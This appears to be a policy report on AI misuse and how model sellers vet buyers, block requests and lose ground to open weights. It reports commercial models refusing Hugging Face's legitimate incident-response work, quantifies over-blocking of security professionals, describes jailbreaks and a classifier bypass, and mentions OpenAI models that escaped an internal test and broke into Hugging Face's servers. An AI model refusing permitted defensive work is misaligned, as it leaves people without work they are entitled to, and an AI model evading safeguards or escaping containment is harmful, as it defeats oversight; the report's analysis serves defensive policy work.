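Models help fraudsters mainly by letting them deceive more people at once. Anthropic found a China-based company that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and pose as many of their users, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The company also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and reassure suspicious users.

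The figures are a good measure of the fraud's reach but not of its harm. Anthropic did not report how much money users lost, or how many people the company behind the fraud could have deceived with hired writers alone. OpenAI has found similar uses but has measured their scale less precisely. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and conversations with victims. TechRadar reported that in August 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of another Cambodian operation, which ran romance, investment and fake-police scams.

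Restricting only the strongest models would do little to prevent this misuse. Claude's messages in the dating apps looked like ordinary role-play, and a much weaker model could have written them. Fraud on this scale depends on many accounts and text that costs little to generate, so limits on account creation and payments are likely to matter more than limits on model capability.

### Whether misuse needs a frontier model

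Skeptics argue that this is true of most documented misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, and concluded that misusers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". VulnCheck's researchers found that much of the AI-generated attack code published in 2025 did not work, according to CIO Dive. Garrity thinks that the danger of frontier models is overhyped relative to the evidence so far, and that access to them is more likely to help defenders. Anthropic's September 2026 report found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos; the attackers had used the company's weaker models. In biology, physical work still stops most beginners, whatever model they use.

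The main reply is that most of this evidence comes from before a jump in capability in 2026 or from weaker models. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who had judged the two models equal had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

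The jump was in exploiting flaws, since most of the tests measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure of a jump in finding them. At 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

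In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found the model to be "a step up over previous frontier models", with significant gains on simulated attacks that take many steps. The model completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. However, the journalist Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

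This evidence weakens the skeptics' argument about future misuse more than their account of misuse so far. The public had access to a Mythos-class model for only about two months of the period that Anthropic's September report covers, and only with safeguards. The absence of known attacks may mean that the safeguards worked, that attackers had not yet adapted, or that older models were good enough for them. Epoch AI expects that if such capabilities became widely available, organizations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

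The biology trials have a similar weakness, because nobody has repeated the large laboratory trial with 2026 models. Anthropic says it could clearly show that its 2025 models were too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance. Anthropic is expressing uncertainty, and it has some interest in doing so because it sells vetted access to its biology tools. Still, the laboratory trial tested mid-2025 models, so it cannot settle what a model released in late 2026 can do.

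### What incident reports cannot show

Reported incidents show that some people misuse models, but they are a poor guide to how many. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones. The 832 banned accounts are a subset of those it investigated, and it did not publish the total number of users they came from. Without that number, nobody can work out m, the share of users who intend serious harm. Success rates with and without the model are even harder to estimate, because investigators see what attackers did with Claude but have no comparison group that attacked without it.

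Each provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misusers may use different models at different stages of their work. In the dating-app fraud, Claude wrote the personas' messages, another model suggested replies for the hired workers, and a third made the pictures. A provider may therefore miss the fraud because the part it sees looks harmless, and two providers may each count the same group.

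Providers' reports of misuse probably underrepresent misusers who hide well. Anthropic observes that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones make their requests look legitimate. Its reports can therefore make misuse look more amateurish than it is. Providers also have commercial reasons to publish some cases and withhold others, since a report can advertise their vigilance or reveal that their safeguards failed.

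A provider sees even less when people run a model on their own computers. Anthropic found a consultant using Claude to build a surveillance platform designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. It banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering. But the platform used a model running locally, so the ban had no effect on it.

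## How sellers screen buyers and block harmful uses

Sellers check customers at several points, from when a customer opens an account to when the company closes it. A security engineer at a hospital network, for example, might want to use a frontier model to find flaws in the hospital's software before criminals do. The engineer's requests would look much like those of a criminal searching the same software.

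### Opening an account

To open an ordinary account, a buyer needs little more than contact details and a means of payment. These show that someone can pay and give the seller something to block later, but they reveal little about who will use the account. Anyone who steals a customer's access key gets past every check that the customer passed.

The seller can also see where a connection appears to come from and which country issued the payment card. This is enough to turn away many customers in unsupported countries, but not those who buy through an intermediary elsewhere. Neither reveals citizenship, which is why Anthropic could not single out foreign nationals in June. The export-control order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and the seller can't tell a French engineer working in Boston from an American colleague. Passport checks could establish each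 person's nationality, but a hospital's account may serve thousands of employees and automated programs, and the seller would still have to know who was behind each request.

Ownership is easier to check because companies leave records. A seller can look up a firm's registered owners to apply a rule such as Anthropic's ban on companies majority-owned from excluded countries. But the check is only as reliable as the records, and an employee of a banned company can still try to buy a personal subscription.

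### Applying for fewer restrictions

The engineer now has a public account, but according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models have safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. To do the blocked work, the engineer has to apply to a trusted-access program, which gives vetted buyers a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets.

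Anthropic's first such program for Mythos models, Project Glasswing, was by invitation. It began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organizations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

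The US government also influenced who got access. After the June suspension, it approved some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and is open to applications from security teams. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier, Specialized Access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). At the end of November, the company opened the program to US public-sector security teams on Amazon's government cloud, as Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) describes. Approved customers there can, for the first time, use Mythos on work covered by US arms-export rules.

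OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. The scheme has two tiers, Blue and Red. For each application, OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen security more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it adds | Main duties |
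|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams and individual researchers | Fewer blocks on defensive work, such as incident response and malware analysis | Data retention; phishing-resistant login and no API keys from December 15, 2026 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only | Penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission | Data retention; stricter identity and security checks |
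| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Former Glasswing members, among others | The fewest blocks | Data retention; the strictest checks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but not normally on the newest | Internal use on authorized systems; no resale |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | As for Blue; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval and a verified security setup |

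The details of Anthropic's tiers come from a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Under both companies' rules, the hospital engineer could apply individually for the lowest tier but would need an employer to apply for a higher one.

Versions for vetted users can do much more than standard ones. OpenAI published an example in which a user asked GPT-5.5 to demonstrate a known flaw in web software. The standard version flagged the chat or offered harmless help, such as a tool to check whether a system was vulnerable. The version for vetted users built a vulnerable test server and wrote code to attack it. CyberScoop reported a later test in which the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95%. A model can fail such a request because it lacks the skill or because its safeguards block it, so the gap doesn't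 measure skill alone.

Vetted access has also produced results for defenders. Some organizations in Anthropic's early program reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight production systems in 12 days, work the firm says would normally take a larger team several months. These are participants' own reports, and none shows how much a public model would have found.

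### Selling the result instead of the model

A hospital may have no team that could pass the vetting or use the model well. Both companies therefore let customers benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos 5 would scan customers' code in its Claude Security product. The customer gets findings and proposed repairs, and a person must approve every repair. Buying the scan gives the customer no other access to Mythos (TNW, 2026).

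OpenAI lets security firms use its Daybreak models on their customers' behalf. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists 16 of these partners, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. The partners do not hand the model over to their customers. Depending on the job, a partner may have to verify identities, agree on which systems it will test, log its work and keep a person in charge.

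These arrangements give an intruder less to steal, since a hospital that never had the model cannot leak access to it. Someone must still check that the customer owns the software, because a list of unrepaired flaws in a hospital's systems would also be useful to a thief.

### Trusted access in biology

Life scientists have a similar problem because the knowledge needed to design a gene therapy overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous. In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences, and limited it to users it considered trusted. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) questioned who gets to define a legitimate user, especially for researchers outside Western institutions. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic started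 a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its cybersecurity one when it released Mythos 5.1.

Vetting may work less well in biology than in cybersecurity. A security team can often show which systems it is responsible for, while a virologist's legitimate work may involve the same organisms that worry the seller. A university post shows that a buyer has training and access to a laboratory, but a dangerous user would need both of these too.

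### What vetting can establish

A careful review can establish who the applicants are, whom they work for and whether that employer has a plausible need, but not what they will do once approved. Daybreak's rules allow tests only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Code doesn't show who owns it, so OpenAI mostly has to trust the customer and punish abuse that it discovers later.

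Several duties in the table address a different danger, that someone else will use an approved account. Phishing-resistant login makes stolen passwords less useful. Customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API must connect from network addresses they have registered in advance, so a stolen key alone is not enough to get access. OpenAI also applies its standard safeguards by default, even to approved customers, and an administrator has to turn on the reduced safeguards for particular people or projects. Ordinary traffic, such as a chatbot for the hospital's patients, therefore stays under the standard rules.

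### Checking each request

Suppose the engineer hasn't yet received approval and asks the public model to look for flaws. Several layers of safeguards apply to the request. OpenAI trains its models to refuse prohibited help and runs classifiers on each answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the answer may pause while a larger model checks the whole conversation to determine whether the answer should be released. Anthropic diverted flagged Fable 5 requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

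A classifier can detect that a request resembles part of an attack, but not why the user wants the answer. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, as well as ambiguous ones, such as an engineer's search for flaws, and some that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic diverted most requests because it was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons-related topics was enough.

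The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, so the user gains little that is dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only one dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors, so an attacker who finds one can use it at every stage of an attack.

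Before the June launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a paid search for weaknesses in Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners tried single-message harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. However, the UK's AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. It aims to make jailbreaking take enough time and resources that it can detect jailbreaks before anyone uses them widely.

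### The Amazon report

The Amazon report that led to the June suspension showed that a user could get past Fable 5's classifiers, but not that the user would gain anything unusual. Since weaker models could do the same tasks, Anthropic classed the bypass as minor and said it had exposed only routine defensive work. Anyone who has Amazon's report could check whether weaker models can do those tasks, because the models are publicly available.

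Although Anthropic considered the problem minor, it still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones. Government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which inconveniences programmers.

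The dispute was hard to settle partly because AI companies had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting one. Its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
2. **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
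3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Capability gain measures the marginal risk of a jailbreak, and the Amazon bypass would score low on it. Anthropic did not specify in June how to combine the four scores. Suppose everyone knows a jailbreak and anyone can use it, but it unlocks only what a weaker model already offers. Averaging the scores would rate it as moderately serious, while multiplying them, as with the factors in misuse risk, would put it close to zero.

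### A hundred false alarms for each catch

Even a very accurate classifier blocks far more legitimate requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 legitimate ones. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests stops 990 of them. If it also blocks 1% of the legitimate requests, it stops 99,990 of those, or about 101 for each harmful request it stops.

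The seller can make the classifier stricter or more lenient. The table below adds two hypothetical alternatives. In one, a wider safety margin catches 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. In the other, the original classifier sends every request it flags to a second reviewer, which releases 95% of the legitimate ones but also mistakenly releases 10% of the harmful ones.

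| Policy | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 101 |
| Wider margin | 999 | 1 | 199,980 | 200 |
| Original plus second reviewer | 891 | 109 | About 5,000 | 5.6 |

The wider margin blocks nine more harmful requests but also 99,990 more legitimate ones, or 11,110 for each additional harmful request blocked. If each wrongly blocked request wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the wider margin is worthwhile only if those nine harmful requests would have done more than $11,110 of harm each, on average. That may well be true of requests that could help start an epidemic, but it is much less likely for routine questions about computer security. The second reviewer prevents most of the false alarms but lets through about 11 times as many harmful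 requests.

False alarms also affect some customers much more than others. Suppose 200,000 of the day's legitimate requests concern security and 90% of the original classifier's false alarms fall on them. The classifier would then block 45% of legitimate security requests and 0.1% of all other legitimate requests. Most customers would hardly notice the safeguards, but the hospital engineer would find the model nearly unusable.

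Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This average doesn't separate harmful requests from false alarms or show which professions the false alarms affected. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recommends separate measurements of how much misuse default safeguards deter and how much legitimate work they hinder. Fable 5 did make each false alarm less disruptive, because diverted users still got an answer from a capable model.

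### Watching the account

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that recognizes a request once will often recognize a reworded version. But a persistent attacker still gets many chances if the seller judges each request in isolation. Looking at the whole account lets the seller notice repeated failures.

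A seller has to keep records to detect misuse across conversations. Anthropic's rule is to keep data for 30 days, and it promised to delete the data after that in almost all cases, not to train models on it, and to log every time an employee looked at it. OpenAI reviews flagged accounts across conversations to tell persistent attackers from security professionals, who may use the same technical terms for years without harming anyone.

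Vetted customers often accept more monitoring than the public. Eligible customers can use the public Fable 5.2 with no data retention, but everyone in the Cyber Verification Program must allow retention. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. The seller has removed some of the checks on individual requests, so it needs another way to notice abuse. But retention is awkward for a hospital or a bank, whose security work involves its most sensitive data. As a compromise, OpenAI lets customers use GPT-6 Cyber with no data retention after they set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

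Even complete records don't show what users do with an answer after they copy it elsewhere. When the seller finds abuse, it can suspend the account. This immediately stops further help from that account, but it doesn't undo what the user has already done or keep the same person from returning under another name. The covert platform for life-science researchers that Anthropic banned in May was back within days. A mistaken suspension can also do harm, particularly if it cuts off the hospital engineer responding to an attack.

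### The Hugging Face refusals

In July 2026, these safeguards hindered an investigation at Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models. The company had discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, and its security team wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models the team tried blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

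The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The team finished the analysis in hours and said such work would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

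The case is stronger evidence that safeguards restrict defenders than that they fail to restrict attackers, though some commentators took it as evidence of both. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. They had not come through a public sales channel, so the case does not show whether the safeguards on commercial models stop paying criminals. It also does not show how many attacks those safeguards prevented elsewhere in the same month. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, even though, as a company that hosts open models, it had reason to make that argument.

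The refusals delayed Hugging Face, but nothing in its account suggests that they changed the outcome. Another victim might have fared worse. Hugging Face had the computers and expertise to run a large model at short notice, and the hospital in the example probably would not have them.

Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, went too far when she argued in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way around its safeguards. OpenAI already ran Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic's verification program gave vetted organizations reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, as SecurityWeek reported in August. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions neither program, so its case doesn't show that vetted access would have failed.

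Both companies now list incident response among the uses of their lowest tiers. A team still has to get approval in advance, and approval for Daybreak Blue alone does not relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship.

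## How restricted capabilities reach excluded buyers anyway

Hugging Face got around the refusals in July by downloading another company's model, and an attacker can do the same. A substitute is another model or route that gives an excluded person roughly the ability a seller is withholding. An excluded buyer needs only one of the routes below to work, so a seller has to worry about all of them.

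| Route | Who can use it | How fast it works | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | A few well-funded companies and governments | Weeks for a close rival, much longer for others | A model of their own |
| Published open weights | Anyone with enough hardware or a hosting service | Usually months after the best closed models | A somewhat older level of ability, permanently |
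| Distillation | Companies that can already train models | Copying can start within a day of a release; training takes longer | Some of the original's abilities |
| Resale and false accounts | Anyone who can pay a reseller | Almost immediately | The public version with its safeguards, until the seller bans the account |
| Theft of weights | Most plausibly intelligence services and insiders | Immediately, if it succeeds | The complete model |

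A substitute can be useful without matching all of the restricted model's capabilities. Commey points out that one may be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out a break-in on its own.

Close rivals can develop similar abilities quickly. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests the same month. By August, four closed models on public sale had completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before Mythos Preview, although the testers had switched off the four models' safeguards.

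Smaller companies can develop models that trail the leading ones. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the model Hugging Face used, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much every two days on computing for future models. Z.ai also had money from investors, and it may have learned from its rivals' models as well as from its own research.

Theft would give an attacker the newest model without the classifiers that run outside it. The clearest precedent is the 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model, but the leaker had been given the file, and passing it on was easier than breaking into a developer's servers. Successful spies rarely disclose what they have taken, so the public record is a poor guide to how often theft happens.

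### Distillation and resale

Developers routinely train small, cheap models on the answers of their own larger ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude's answers without permission. It reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

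According to Anthropic, the companies bought access to Claude through proxy services, which resell it in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. One service ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours after Anthropic released it during MiniMax's campaign.

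Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other firms. But it published its conclusions without the underlying records, and its post includes no reply from the accused companies. It also used the case to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between illicit copying and standard industry practice is disputed.

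The disclosure also doesn't show how much the copying helped. In June, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested how well the three models turn known flaws into attacks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5, so if Z.ai did copy those models, it captured only part of what they could do.

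Safeguards offer some protection against distillation, because a company can copy only the answers it receives. Fable 5 diverted most of the dangerous cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so a distiller would have learned little from the answers. But the three campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and using software tools. These skills are also useful in cyberattacks, and Anthropic can't withhold them without giving up much of its business.

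Resellers also supply people who only want to use a model, as the covert platform for life-science researchers did. Those customers get the strongest public version almost immediately. To get a restricted version such as Mythos, a reseller would have to pass vetting or gain control of an approved customer's account.

### How far open models lag

Testers measure how quickly open weights catch up by finding an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method in July 2026 to GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models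 released between January and September 2025.

The July result did not settle whether an open model could soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, one had matched Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic launched in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested a Moonshot model that went on sale in October and became downloadable in November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one small simulated company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts.

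Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, though OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. No people were defending the networks, so the tests don't show that Kimi could break into a well-protected company.

CAISI and Epoch AI have made similar comparisons, some for general ability and some for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects that group's estimates.

| Tester and date | Open model | Ability tested | Approximate lag |
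|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open models | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models since January | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
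| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 5 months |

These estimates don't show a steady trend. AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since then. Both open and closed models are improving quickly.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private results are probably more accurate. CAISI found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 roughly equaled the best American models in mathematics competitions, but it scored 42% on CAISI's private software test,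 compared with 80% for Mythos Preview.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what an attacker could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result in the test, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41. An attacker who needed that ability would have gained little from Kimi K3, however close it came to the closed models on other tasks.

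### From a download to a working system

Moonshot began selling hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights 11 days later. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights) and uses 104 billion at a time. Using under 4% of the parameters at each step saves a lot of computation, but the chips still have to hold nearly all of them in memory because the next step may need different ones. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold only about a twentieth of the file.

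An intelligence service or a large company could meet these requirements, while a lone criminal or a small hospital probably could not. Most people would have to use a hosting service. Seven offered Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host can monitor its customers and refuse dangerous requests, but it might not do so. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 through several providers to write attacks on the Firefox browser, and no provider blocked the work.

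Open models also tend to cost less to run. AISI estimated the cost of one long simulated attack, in which a model processes 100 million tokens:

| Model | Cost of one long run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

For the price of one run on Opus, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But V4-Pro got less far into the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older than V4-Pro and cheaper than Opus. Repeated attempts help much more with tasks a model can sometimes do than with steps it always fails. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI based its figures on the developers' advertised prices, so costs would differ for someone running the models on other hardware.

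People with ordinary computers wait longer for restricted capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within about a year. For opportunists who want to avoid a hosting service, restriction may therefore cause a longer delay than the headline lag suggests.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Moonshot's last chance to reconsider publishing Kimi K3 was in the 11 days before release, because it cannot recall or update copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can also make the model more dangerous by training it further or giving it better tools, so a safety test on release day can't show the most harm the model could later cause.

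Anyone with the file can also train out the model's refusals, but often this isn't necessary. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, yet never refused when asked to build working exploits as a technical exercise. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results point the same way.

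Some open-weight developers now take more care before they publish. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because of the model's hacking ability and tested the model with vetted security partners, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Even so, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and refused none of the tasks. The reduction may have lowered its performance, but it could still carry out a complete attack on a small network.

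Licenses give developers some control over large commercial users. In 2025, Kimi K2's license required only that very large products display the model's name. Kimi K3's license requires companies that sell hosted access to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Tunguz reports that Z.ai set the revenue threshold for its flagship GLM-5.3 at $10 billion and requires hosts above it to pass a security review.

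Moonshot's license condition looks mainly commercial, while Z.ai's could improve security at the biggest cloud companies. Neither will stop a criminal who runs the model privately and ignores the license. Z.ai's threshold also exempts smaller hosts, which may have the weakest checks.

Permanence is one of the main attractions of open weights for legitimate users. A hospital that has built its defenses around a downloaded model doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

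### What a few months can buy

Restricting the best closed models can help cybersecurity even if open models catch up within months, because defenders can repair flaws before anyone attacks them. In July, Lawfare read a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as saying roughly that such restrictions are pointless, and agreed that "the genie is out of the bottle". But Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software during their head start. If they repaired a flaw in time, a later open model can't exploit it on an updated machine.

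The difficulty is getting the repairs to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped in Firefox. The model used the repairs to find the flaws and build working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, although the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on preparation and testing. They spent a similar amount on Chrome without success.

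A head start of several months is long enough to find and repair many flaws, but defenders can lose the benefit if they publish a repair days before users receive it. Mozilla can respond by keeping repairs private for longer or shipping them sooner. Hospitals with old equipment have a harder problem, because some of their machines may go unrepaired for longer than the head start lasts.

The lag may also depend on restriction. If followers rely heavily on distillation, a seller that blocks copying slows them down, and one that published its weights would reduce the lag to zero. Restriction would matter less if followers mostly develop their models independently. The estimates can't separate the effects of distillation and independent development, so they don't show how quickly open models would catch up under a different policy.

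In biology, a few months are much less useful for preparation. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and British and American regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. That was exceptionally fast, and the vaccine makers knew which virus they were fighting, whereas defenders preparing for an attack wouldn't know which pathogen to expect. They could improve ventilation, stockpile masks and build systems for detecting outbreaks, but doing any of these on a large scale takes years.

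A delay can still prevent harm even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose wide access to some biological capability would add a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. Delaying access by six months would avoid about half a percentage point of risk, or 50,000 expected deaths. The same delay would prevent far less harm if the capability mostly helped people commit small frauds.

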